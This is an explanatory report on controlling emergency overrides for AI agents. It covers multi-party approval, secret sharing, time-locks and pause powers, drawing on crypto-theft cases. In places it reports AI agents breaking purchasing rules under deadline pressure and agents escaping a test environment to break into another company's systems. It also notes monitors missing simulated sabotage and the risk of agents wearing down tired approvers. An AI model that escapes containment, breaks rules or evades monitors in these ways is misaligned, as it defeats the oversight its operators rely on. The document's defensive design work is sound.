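Each possible cause would produce different results. If time pressure itself is the problem, a deadline will increase violations even when a permitted action would work. If the problem is an impossible demand, violations will rise whenever no permitted action works, with or without a deadline. If a checkable signal helps the agent follow the rule, both increases will be smaller when the system reports the approval status. More than one of these could be true.

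Using 25 trials per condition, as in the toner experiment, would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 140 trials per condition. They would need several times as many to show that the rise is smaller with a signal than without one. That is feasible in a simulation, and it would be worth including the strongest current models, which are the most likely to get access to production.

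The system's report should also come in three forms: approved, refused and unavailable. An agent might obey every refusal and still restart the checkout when the approval service doesn't respond. If so, the company should set the system to report an explicit refusal whenever the service is down, rather than rely on the agent to treat silence as a refusal. A check outside the model would still have to block agents that ignore the report.

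## Requiring several people to open the gate

A check outside the model can stop an AI agent from restarting the checkout, but it can't stop a person who holds the emergency key. If one key-holder is enough, a thief needs only one stolen account, or one security lead who approves too quickly at 2 a.m. Multi-signature approval, the k-of-n rule that Ronin used, requires k of the n key-holders to approve, so a thief needs k stolen accounts or hasty approvals. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) list three forms of emergency authority on blockchains: fixed groups of signers, appointed councils and full votes.

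To require several people to open the gate, a company can count approvals in software, split the key into pieces, or divide a signing key so that nobody has to put it back together to use it. The choice determines what an attacker must compromise to open the gate.

### Counting approvals

The engineer asks to restart the checkout. The approval service saves the exact command and notifies the five key-holders. When one of them approves, the service checks that this person is on the list and hasn't already voted. Once it has k approvals, it runs the command with a credential that only the service holds.

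To forge an override, a thief must take over k key-holders' accounts or the service itself. An administrator who can edit the list, set k to 1 or read the stored credential can bypass the rule without anyone else's approval, so changing the rule should require as many approvals as an override. Blockchains reduce this danger by having a public program count signatures that each signer makes with a separate key. The count can still overstate how many parties approved, as it did at Ronin, where one company's systems could produce another organization's signature.

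Requiring several people to open the gate leaves a clear record of who approved what. But it needs a working approval service, which the engineer doesn't have at 2 a.m.

### Splitting the key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 for splitting a secret number, such as the key to a file containing the emergency password, into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it.

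For k = 2, the method uses a straight line. Two points determine a line, while many different lines pass through a single point. The company hides the secret where the line crosses the vertical axis and gives each key-holder one point on the line. As a toy example, take the secret 42 and a random slope of 15, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 97. Key-holder number x receives

share(x) = 42 + 15x (mod 97)

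so the five shares are 57, 72, 87, 5 and 20. In an emergency, key-holders 2 and 4 enter their shares into a computer. For that pair, the formula for the secret is twice the first share minus the second, which gives 2 × 72 − 5 = 139, and 139 leaves a remainder of 42. Key-holder 2 alone learns nothing, because for every possible secret from 0 to 96, exactly one slope would have produced a share of 72.

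Real systems use an enormous prime number p instead of 97. For a larger k, they replace the line with a curve that k points determine:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret and the other coefficients are random.

A thief with k − 1 shares, one fewer than needed to rebuild the key, gains nothing. But the whole key exists when the company creates it and again when the key-holders recombine it, and a thief who controls the computer at either moment can take the key without any shares. Once the key-holders recombine the key, they can also use it for anything within its scope. After the restart, the company should replace the key and issue new shares. An advantage of this method is that paper shares in separate safes remain readable when every online service is down.

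### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature avoids recombining the key. A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose production runs an emergency command only if it carries a valid signature from the emergency key. The procedure is then:

1. The key-holders' devices exchange random values and jointly create their shares, so that no device ever holds the whole key.
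2. The engineer sends the restart command to the key-holders.
3. The device of each key-holder who agrees computes a partial signature from the command and its own share.
4. A computer combines any k partial signatures into one ordinary signature.
5. Production checks the signature and runs that one command.

BLS signatures show why this works. A BLS signature is the private key multiplied by H, a value derived from the message. In the toy example, key-holders 2 and 4 would compute 72H and 5H. The combining computer would then calculate 2 × 72H − 5H, which equals 42H (mod 97), the same signature the whole key would produce. In the real scheme, nobody can feasibly work backward from 72H to 72, so the computer never obtains a share or the key.

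A thief must now capture k shares or trick k key-holders into signing. A thief who takes over the combining computer gets only signatures on commands the key-holders approved. The devices can also refresh their shares periodically, which makes older stolen shares useless. But the finished signature usually doesn't reveal who signed, so the devices need to log that separately.

### How many approvals to require

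A higher k makes theft harder but also makes it harder to gather enough people at night. Suppose a company has five key-holders. Each has a 0.7 chance of answering within ten minutes, and attackers have a 0.02 chance of compromising each one within a year. If all these events are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of n occur:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

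C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. The value of p is 0.7 for availability and 0.02 for compromise. The last column of the table adds a 0.5% yearly chance of an event that compromises everyone at once.

| Approvals required | Enough people answer in ten minutes | Attackers compromise enough people in a year | The same, with a shared 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
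| 2 | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.88% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.008% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.00008% | 0.50% |

If the risks are independent, requiring a second approval cuts the danger 25-fold and lowers availability by three percentage points. Requiring a third cuts the danger about another 50-fold, but the company would fail to reach enough people in time in one outage out of six. The inputs are invented, so a company should substitute its own. It could partly measure them by paging its key-holders at random hours.

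These results depend considerably on whether the on-call engineer counts as an approver and on how many key-holders the company appoints. If the engineer is one of the five and counts, one approver is already awake, so availability rises to 99.2% for k = 2 and 91.6% for k = 3. If the engineer doesn't count, requiring three of seven gives 97.1% availability and a 0.026% risk, which is better than two of five on both measures. But a large pool with a low threshold is dangerous. If any two of 50 colleagues could open the gate, attackers would have a 26% chance of compromising at least two of them within a year.

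The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. All five key-holders may log in through the same identity provider, the service that confirms who each person is. A thief who controls it can pose as all of them. A help desk that resets anyone's login creates the same problem, as does one forged message that convinces everybody. If c is the yearly chance of such an event and R is the risk from the independent calculation, the total is

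total risk = c + (1 − c)R

The total never falls below c, however high k goes. In the table, requiring a third approval still lowers availability by 13 points, but with the shared risk included it cuts the danger by less than half. Once it requires two approvals, this company would gain more from reducing c than from raising k further. It could, for instance, put three key-holders on one login system and two on another, and require an approval from each group. A thief who hijacked one system would still lack an approval from the other. With this arrangement, enough people would answer within ten minutes in 88.5% of outages, compared with 83.7% when any three must approve.

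Shared causes of failure also limit availability. If 5% of outages also take down the system that pages the key-holders, availability can't exceed 95%, whatever the value of k. If all the key-holders log in through a single identity provider, its failure can lock them all out, and an attacker who hijacks it can pose as any of them.

### Several signatures on a hidden transaction

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. Bybit kept the money in an offline wallet, and moving it required at least three signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the thieves obtained the required signatures.

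Bybit's staff approved transfers through the website of Safe{Wallet}, an outside service. The attackers altered the site's code through a Safe developer's computer. The site then worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money from this wallet, when it showed a routine transfer but gave the signer a different transaction to sign. After each signature it restored the original details so the other signers would also see a routine transfer. The transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

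In the Bybit theft, the required number of people signed, and their signatures were valid. A rule requiring five signatures would have failed in the same way if all five signers relied on the same website. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* therefore classifies the theft as a supply-chain compromise, an attack through a supplier that the victim trusts.

Signers often confirm a transaction on a separate hardware wallet, which can display it independently of the website. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices would have shown Bybit's signers, though they don't know which ones the signers used. Some would have displayed the altered fields, but mostly as long, unreadable strings of characters. The clearest warning was a single digit indicating that Bybit's wallet would run outside code. It might not have alarmed anyone, because Bybit had deliberately made a similar transaction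 in January.

Rivas and colleagues criticize the signers for approving data they hadn't carefully checked, but also say designers should expect this. The second point matters more for an emergency key. Staff moving a very large sum in a routine transfer didn't decode a string of characters, so a company can't rely on someone doing it at 2 a.m. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only ordinary transfers, whose requests a device could show in plain words, and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies.

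An approver therefore needs an independent and readable view of the request, whether it comes from a crypto wallet or an AI agent. A hardware wallet that displays unreadable data is of little use, and a hijacked website can show a clear but false summary. Podala Narasimha's gate ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact command, which prevents anyone from swapping the command afterward but doesn't prove that the approver's screen showed it. If all the approvers read only the agent's summary, such as "restart checkout", they share a single point of failure. Each approver's device should generate the description from the command itself, using software that neither the agent nor the approval website can change.

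### Approvals collected in advance

Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, used almost exactly the two-of-five rule in the table. Any two members of its five-person Security Council could change its administrative settings with immediate effect. On April 1, 2026, attackers used that power to steal about $285 million.

Drift and outside analysts agree on the main facts. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals obtained prior to execution" and sophisticated social engineering. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes from blockchain records that the attackers induced two council members to sign harmful transactions in advance, probably through phishing or misleading requests, and that nobody stole the signers' keys. BlockSec published this analysis two days after the theft, before Drift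 had released a full account, so exactly what the signers saw is less certain.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires quickly if nobody submits it. The attackers used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so they could collect the approvals and wait for a convenient moment. According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*, the theft itself took roughly 12 minutes. Gizmodo's *Crypto Project Details Alleged 6-Month North Korean Intel Op* (2026) reports that Drift later attributed the theft to a six-month intelligence operation, while some observers blamed the Drift team for incompetence or worse.

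The attackers had to obtain their approvals twice. On March 27, Drift replaced a council member, which invalidated the signatures the attackers had collected. By March 30 they apparently had two valid approvals again. BlockSec suggests the change may even have helped them, since signers expect administrative requests during a transition. Signers would also expect urgent requests during an outage.

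If each of five people independently has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, attackers have a 0.38% chance of compromising two of them in that time. These attackers did it twice in about a week. The 2% estimate may be too low for a platform holding that much money, but the larger error is treating the signers' mistakes as unrelated when one patient group was targeting all of them.

Emergency approvals should expire within minutes, and any change to the list of key-holders should cancel those still outstanding. Drift's change of key-holders did cancel them, but nothing stopped the same deception from working again. An enforced delay before execution might have given someone time to notice.

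### Two-person rules at Google and AI companies

Google applies a two-person rule to much of its production system. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, call it multi-party authorization. They say it stops a single thief or dishonest employee, catches honest mistakes, and leaves a record for later investigations. They advise asking the second person to approve a small, specific action where possible. A colleague who approves "restart the checkout" knows much better what will happen than one who approves an hour of unrestricted access.

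Barrett and colleagues also note that if all of Google's approvers use the same centrally managed type of workstation, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. For very risky operations, Google therefore also sends the request to a secured phone, where the requester must confirm it. This protects against widespread compromise of the workstations but not against a dishonest requester, so they recommend combining it with a second person's approval. Such a phone would also have given Bybit's signers the independent view they needed, as long as it displayed the command readably.

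The second person must be able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers report a request to a security team afterward, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. A junior key-holder may have the same difficulty at 2 a.m. after hearing that two senior colleagues have agreed. The approval screen could help by hiding the other votes until each person has decided.

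Google (2024) requires another employee to approve even emergency access to its most security-critical services, which it calls foundational services. For sufficiently sensitive services, the requester must also cite an ongoing production emergency. Approval gives the requester temporary membership of a role, typically for less than a day.

But Google keeps one exception for lockouts that prevent normal access, when one person can log in to production machines alone with keys stored offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google logs everything typed in such a session. This is a break-glass key with k = 1, needed because the approval system could also fail. A smaller company whose approval service is down faces the same problem, but it could split its last key into Shamir's shares to keep k at 2.

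AI companies apply similar rules to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called in 2023 for multi-party authorization around critical AI infrastructure. By 2025, Anthropic required an employee seeking access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expired automatically. OpenAI also requires multi-party approval for access to its unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

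These rules protect against some threats much better than others. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its protections for model weights are not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who have lasting access to the relevant systems or can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone who can request access under the two-person rule. The rule makes it harder for a thief to exploit one stolen account, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it will stop a capable employee who can request access and has a willing colleague.

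The comparison with operations is also limited because a researcher who waits an hour for access to model weights loses an hour's work, whereas a business whose checkout is down for an hour loses sales. AI companies' use of a two-person rule shows that it is workable for sensitive access, but not that it is fast enough for an outage.

### Approval tiers for AI agents

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a design that covers agents directly. The Microsoft team's system governs more than 20 AI agents that help run a major cloud provider's network. It has three tiers:

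| Tier | How long access lasts | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Indefinitely | Read and diagnose |
| Temporary elevated access | Up to eight hours | Change settings only through a playbook |
| Multi-party approval | One operation | Nothing, since it can't start a request |

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. An agent can recommend a playbook but can't improvise a change. Only people can use break-glass access to reach a network device directly.

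In the payments outage, the agent could diagnose the fault and propose a tested restart playbook. If the restart needed several approvals, the engineer would have to request them, so the agent couldn't send request after request until enough tired people approved. This does little to catch a wrong diagnosis, because the engineer may copy the agent's explanation into the request.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes in eight months and say the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. These are the team's own figures, and they exclude any undetected attempts. They also cover the whole system of restrictions, so we can't tell from them how well several approvers judged a request together. Malik and colleagues do acknowledge the problem that the person an agent acts for must have an active session. When an agent handles an incident after hours, there may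 be no one with an active session.

### Whether a second AI model can be an approver

A second model could answer an approval request within seconds at any hour, so companies will be tempted to count it as one of the k approvers. Some already use AI in related decisions. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a tool in which GPT-4 suggests what access an employee needs, and people stay involved in case it suggests the wrong role. Anthropic has used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files.

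There is a good case for letting a model approve requests. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, an automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Malik and colleagues argue that non-deterministic actors should never authorize their own high-risk operations, whatever their record. That is a good reason to keep an agent from approving its own request, but it doesn't settle whether a different model may approve it. People are also non-deterministic, since they give different answers to the same request on different nights.

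The stronger objection is that the checks may not fail independently. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so it missed 11%. Adding a second check that independently misses 11% would reduce the share missed by both to about 1.2%, but if it missed exactly the same commands, the share would stay at 11%. Two copies of one model would probably both miss close to 11%, because they have the same training and the same weaknesses.

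Choosing a model from another developer may help less than expected. In the toner experiment, models from several developers almost always broke the purchasing rule when they faced a deadline and only a small fine. The rule was weak, and the models were choosing suppliers, not approving commands. Still, the result shows that time pressure, which every outage creates, can make very different models fail together.

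Models can also fail together because they read the same material. If the monitoring data is wrong, or an attacker has planted a false message in the logs, an agent and its reviewer may both conclude that the restart is safe. The reviewer would need its own access to the monitoring data and the command, without the agent's summary. Different people should also control the two models' instructions, so that one administrator can't control both approvals.

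A company could test whether the two models' errors are independent by giving both the same 1,000 dangerous requests mixed with safe ones. If each missed 110 dangerous requests, independent errors would produce about 12 joint misses. A result near 110 would mean the second model catches almost nothing that the first misses. The test should include urgent messages, claims of authority and falsified logs, and a team should try to write requests that deceive both models, because an attacker would look for those. The company would have to repeat the test when either model changed. It should also test pairs of human approvers, whose errors may overlap just as much.

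Until a pair of models passes such a test, a company should let the second model object but not count its approval toward k. Two people might be enough when the model agrees, and three when it objects or doesn't respond. Using the earlier figures, the company could gather enough approvers within ten minutes 96.9% of the time when the model agrees and 83.7% of the time when it doesn't. A faulty model could slow an urgent repair but couldn't block it alone or supply a missing human approval. People might still read less carefully once they know the model has agreed, so the screen should show its verdict only after they vote. If it objects, the system can then request a third person's approval.

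## Delays, veto windows and powers that expire

Requiring more approvals doesn't help once an attacker has collected them all, as happened at Drift Protocol. A time-lock, which is an enforced delay between approving an action and executing it, gives people the attacker hasn't deceived a chance to notice the action and cancel it. The veto window is the part of the delay when a named party can cancel the action.

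### How a time-lock works

Suppose the engineer wants to change the gate's rules so that the operations agent can restart the checkout without approval. With a time-lock, the change would go through five steps:

1. The engineer submits the exact change, and the required key-holders approve it.
2. The system puts the change in a queue that everyone concerned can read, alerts the people who may veto it and starts a clock.
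3. Until the waiting period ends, the system won't make the change, even if the engineer and all the approvers ask it to.
4. During that period, anyone with a veto can cancel the change, and the engineer would then have to start again.
5. When the period ends, the system checks that the change is identical to the one in the queue and carries it out.

An ordinary permission gate blocks an action unless someone approves it, whereas a time-locked change takes effect when the delay ends unless someone vetoes it. The delay therefore protects nobody unless someone reads the queue of pending changes.

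Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, added a two-day time-lock in 2019. The security company OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the code, explained that administrators had previously been able to change the system instantly. With two days' notice, users who disliked a change, or suspected that someone had taken over an administrator's account, could withdraw their money first. A company's customers don't have this protection, because they can't see an internal queue and couldn't easily leave if they saw a change coming, so a delay inside a company is useful mainly because it gives someone time to veto the change.

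Whoever holds the veto needs limits too. OpenZeppelin (2020) describes a later version of Compound in which a "guardian" account could cancel any proposal that had not yet taken effect. Such a guardian could presumably also cancel a proposal to remove it. A company should therefore let the other key-holders remove a veto-holder through a process the veto-holder can't block.

The delay setting also needs protection. An attacker who can set it to zero doesn't have to wait, so a request to shorten the delay should wait for the full current delay. Setting the delay too long by mistake can also do damage. OpenZeppelin warned in 2019 that a malformed request could set an enormous delay and make Compound's time-lock unusable, and Compound responded by capping the delay at 30 days.

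All of these delays are rules that a program enforces. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a cryptographic time-lock puzzle, which enforces a delay by requiring a long calculation. The maker locks a secret, such as a password, with a number that takes a known amount of work to find. To find it, a computer repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. In a toy version with n = 77, starting from 2 gives 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each step needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The maker knows the prime factors of n and can use them to skip to the answer.

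Nobody can cancel such a puzzle after handing it over, because the person solving it needs no one's permission. The company could make the solution worthless by changing the password, but that is a control on the login system. If the outage gets worse, nobody can shorten the wait unless the maker gives out the answer. The wait also depends on the speed of the solver's computer, so an attacker with better hardware gets in sooner. A puzzle suits a secret that should come out eventually whatever happens. Maintenance rarely fits that description, because people may need to stop a repair or bring it forward.

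### How long to wait

A simple model can illustrate what the best delay depends on. Suppose that a share p of override requests is malicious and that each of these causes a loss L if it goes ahead. Each honest request costs the company c for every hour of delay. Watchers notice misuse at a rate of r per hour and cancel the request as soon as they do. The chance that they still haven't noticed after T hours is e^(−rT), so the expected cost of a request is

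cost(T) = p L e^(−rT) + (1 − p) c T

A longer delay catches more misuse but costs honest users more. The total is lowest when one more minute of waiting costs as much as it saves, which happens at

T = (1/r) ln(p r L / ((1 − p) c))

If this is negative, the best delay is zero.

Suppose 5% of requests are malicious, each malicious request causes a loss of $2 million, and delay costs $10,000 an hour. With no delay, the expected cost is $100,000 per request. The table shows how much the best delay reduces this cost.

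| Average time to notice misuse | r (per hour) | Best delay | Expected cost with that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 28 minutes | $5,400 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 2.4 hours | $31,900 |
| 10 hours | 0.1 | 31 minutes | $99,900 |

A delay of about half an hour is best for both very attentive and very inattentive watchers. Attentive watchers have caught 99% of misuse by then, so there is little reason to wait longer. With inattentive watchers, who have caught only 5%, the delay saves about $130 per request, but waiting for them to catch more would cost more than it saves. If watchers take more than about ten and a half hours on average to catch misuse, the company shouldn't delay requests. If nobody is watching, a delay is worth little, and the company would gain more from better monitoring than from a longer wait.

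The best delay depends just as much on the cost of the outage. If every hour of delay cost $100,000, the best delay would be about three minutes, even if watchers noticed misuse within an hour on average. A two-day wait may be reasonable for a lasting change to the gate's rules, but it is too long for restarting the checkout at 2 a.m.

The model favors delays because it assumes that watchers would eventually notice every misuse, and tests of AI monitoring suggest they would not. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Those attacks were specially designed, and the monitoring was looking for sabotage by an AI, not for bad requests in a queue. But if half of all malicious requests looked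 harmless however long anyone studied them, then with r at 1 per hour the best delay would fall to 1.7 hours and the expected cost would rise from $31,900 to $75,300, including $50,000 that no delay could remove.

Attackers can also respond to the delay, so neither p nor r is fixed. They may submit a request before a holiday, when watchers are slow, or give up because the wait is too long.

### A delay that held back a repair

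By 2021, holders of Compound's token, COMP, voted on every change to the service. OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective* describes a process with two days for discussion, three days of voting and two days in the time-lock. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, this process was meant to keep anyone from pushing malicious code through quickly and to take the company that built Compound out of the main decisions.

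An update to how Compound rewards its users with COMP took effect on September 29, 2021. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that it had passed by 729,781 votes to none. The update contained a bug that let users in certain markets claim far more COMP than they should have.

Days of public notice had therefore failed to expose the bug. The unanimous vote is also weak evidence that many people had read the code, because a few people often control most of the votes in organizations governed by token holders. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) was able to compare minimum turnout with delegates' voting power in 38 such organizations. In about two-thirds of them, the largest delegate could meet the minimum alone. A company can make the same mistake by sending every queued change to 20 people and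 assuming that at least one reads it.

After September 29, the delay held up the fix for the bug. Robert Leshner, who founded the company behind Compound, said there were no tools to switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Compound's emergency role, the pause guardian, could instantly stop new deposits, borrowing and some other functions, but not reward payments.

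Within hours of the bug's discovery, a member proposed suspending all rewards. Most votes favored the proposal, but its author canceled it on October 6 because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. A fix that avoided this problem took effect on October 8, nine days after the faulty update. Leshner had first estimated the worst case at 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million at the time. By October 14, according to Compound Digest, users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, and about 200,000 more were still outstanding.

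After the incident, Tally, which makes voting software for such organizations, raised the possibility of shorter delays in its newsletter. But a shorter delay for every change would also help someone trying to pass a malicious one. A narrower remedy would have been a switch that stopped only the affected reward payments, like the "red-button" Google used in June 2025. Compound could have approved that switch in advance through the slow process.

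A public queue can also expose a flaw before the repair takes effect, a risk Compound faced in 2022. Auditors had found a flaw in its market for TrueUSD, a digital dollar, where users had placed about $88 million. A repair would be visible for seven days before it took effect, and OpenZeppelin, by then Compound's security adviser, worried that a skilled attacker could work out the flaw in that time. Pausing the market would have protected Compound immediately, but it would also have alerted attackers to look for the same flaw in other services, as many as 30 of which might have had it.

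OpenZeppelin instead told TrueUSD's developers privately and planned to give them 24 hours to commit to a fix. Compound's pause guardian stood ready in case they refused. The developers deployed the fix on February 23, the day of the first meeting, and nobody lost any money. A company can reduce this risk by showing the details of a security repair only to the people who can veto it, but then fewer people will check it for mistakes.

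### An emergency procedure that helped the attacker

Beanstalk, another Ethereum project, issued its own digital dollar and let its users vote on changes. Halborn's *Explained* describes Beanstalk's emergency procedure, which could bypass the standard process. A proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it won two-thirds of the vote. The designers presumably meant the high threshold to make up for the short wait.

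In April 2022, an attacker submitted proposals that would transfer Beanstalk's assets, then waited out the 24-hour delay. On April 17, the attacker took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no security. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* says the loan included about $350 million in one digital currency. Depositing the borrowed money in Beanstalk gave the attacker enough votes to pass the proposal and take the assets. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own account, puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. CertiK puts the total loss at $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

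The emergency procedure shortened the time that people had to read the malicious proposals. The 24-hour wait also came before the attacker had the votes, so the proposals may not have looked urgent to anyone who saw them. The attacker then won the vote and carried out the transfer immediately. If the wait had come after the vote, people would have had a day to ask why two-thirds of the votes suddenly favored giving everything away.

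Beanstalk's developers say the attack alerted them immediately, and they then shut off voting and paused the system. But they reacted to the theft, not to the proposals that had been waiting since the day before. So how quickly a company's staff notice outages doesn't show how well a time-lock will work. To estimate that, the company would have to plant harmful-looking changes in the queue and measure how long people take to veto them.

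An AI agent's requests could go through the same sequence. If the gate requires a one-hour wait but starts the clock when the agent files a request, a request left unapproved all afternoon could run the moment a tired engineer approves it at 2 a.m. The clock should start at the final approval, and only approvals from people who already held keys when the request arrived should count.

### A power to stop that ran out

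Balancer runs an exchange where people trade from shared pools of digital currencies. When it launched its second version in 2021, its staff could pause the system in an emergency, but this power expired after a few months. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* describes an extra key for the early period. A handful of people in different time zones controlled it because the usual group of signers might have been too slow. The key could pause the system but couldn't access users' money.

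Balancer deliberately made its power to pause the exchange expire. Its *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that nobody could know who would control the project years later, and that a permanent power would let those people shut the exchange forever. Balancer had assumed that any serious flaw would surface within three months of launch, an assumption it now calls "hopelessly naive".

In 2023, thieves exploited a flaw in some of Balancer's pools. The next year, Balancer members concluded that pausing could have prevented all the losses if every affected pool had allowed it. Balancer introduced a new kind of pool, v6, with a four-year window for pausing, and planned to stop people from creating more pools of the previous kind, v5. Existing v5 pools still couldn't be paused because their six-month windows had expired.

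On November 3, 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in both kinds of pool and took more than $100 million across nine blockchains. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the company had reported the same weakness in October 2021, while auditing other Balancer pools, but couldn't tell then whether it was exploitable there. The weakness therefore lasted years longer than a six-month window.

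An automatic monitor from the security company Hypernative had permission to pause the v6 pools. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the monitor acted on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later Balancer had frozen all the v6 pools it could. ForkLog, citing Balancer's preliminary findings, reports that the pause spared the v6 pools from extensive losses and that v5 pools suffered most. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025) quotes a Balancer statement that many of the affected pools were "outside the pause window".

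The same attack hit the v5 and v6 pools at the same time, so the difference between them is unusually good evidence that the expiry mattered. However, the pools also differed in age and in how much money they held, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

Defenders who couldn't pause the older pools tried to empty them before the attackers did. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, record that Balancer and the security company Certora removed about $4.1 million from older pools that were still at risk. Outside rescuers recovered another $3.9 million, not counting a larger separate rescue. These efforts were useful, but they were improvised substitutes for a pause power that Balancer had allowed to lapse.

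For its third version, Balancer set the window for pausing the core of the exchange to four years, the longest it expected that version to last. A pause that begins on the final day can last up to six months, which leaves time for a repair. Users can withdraw their money even during a pause, so whoever controls the power to pause can't use that money as leverage.

A company that runs its own AI agent has much less reason than Balancer to put an expiry date on the power to stop it. Balancer was protecting its users from its own future leaders, but a company is entitled to switch off its own agent. The power should last as long as the agent does, though an individual's authority to use it can lapse. In Lido's *Circuit breaker*, a design for another Ethereum service, a person can trigger a pause only within a set period after sending a "heartbeat", a signal that shows they still have access.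 This removes people who have left or lost their keys, but somebody must watch for missed signals, or the company may find out during an emergency that no one is authorized.

Powers that widen access should expire quickly, and renewing them should take effort. Elem and Talmon point out that governments often renew emergency powers until they become routine. Israel has renewed its state of emergency repeatedly since 1948, partly because some of its laws may depend on the emergency remaining in force. A company could get into the same position if its ordinary repair scripts start to rely on a permission granted during an outage. Renewal should require new approvals from people who can see how the permission has been used since the last approval.

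### Fast stopping, slow permission

Several of these services let a few people stop the system immediately but make restarting it slower. Compound's pause guardian could originally both stop functions and restore them. After the 2019 audit, Compound removed the guardian's power to restore functions, leaving it only to the time-locked administrator. *Pausable/Unpausable admin*, from the lending service Gearbox, says a single key may hold the power to pause but several signers should control the power to resume. Base's *Pause activity* also separates the two roles, so that more people can stop a token than can restart it.

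Stopping an agent by mistake usually does less harm than wrongly giving it permission to act. If someone stops the operations agent by mistake, the company loses some of the agent's work until people restart it. If someone wrongly gives the agent permission to delete databases, the company may lose the data for good. A thief with a key that can only stop things can cause an outage but can't take the data or the money.

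For the operations agent, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Who may make it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent or withdraw a permission | Any on-call engineer, or an automatic monitor | None |
| Resume with the same permissions | Two people | Until they know why it stopped |
| Add one permission for tonight | Two people | A few minutes |
| Add a lasting permission | Three people | One day |
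| Change the delay, the approvers or the veto-holders | Three people | At least as long as the current delay |

The exact numbers would depend on the company's own costs. The pattern also gives an AI monitor a useful role, because a second model that is too unreliable to approve an agent's request may still be reliable enough to stop one. In January 2026, Hypernative proposed letting its monitor pause Balancer's newest pools as well, through a program that can only pause. A false alarm would interrupt trading but couldn't release any money.

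OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its human responders after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, responders must now pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Responders who are still unsure must therefore pause the agent, whereas a time-lock lets an action proceed unless someone vetoes it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

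Whether an action counts as stopping depends on its effects, not its name. Switching off a monitor stops a program but makes it easier for an agent to misbehave unseen, and shutting down a gate that fails open lets everything through, so both should follow the slow rules. A simple test is whether the action lets anyone do something they couldn't do before.

### When stopping does harm or a repair can't wait

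Stopping isn't always safe. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI systems with other machines that people have to interrupt, such as escalators. Anyone may press an escalator's red stop button, but a sudden stop without cause can injure riders. Likewise, halting an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. In the payments case, stopping the agent may also end the only repair in progress.

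The power to stop a system can also benefit whoever holds it. OpenZeppelin warned in 2019 that Compound's guardian could suspend the forced sale of collateral from failing loans. A dishonest guardian could make risky bets and suspend the sales if the bets went badly. The guardian could also interfere with the appointment of a replacement until Compound changed the code.

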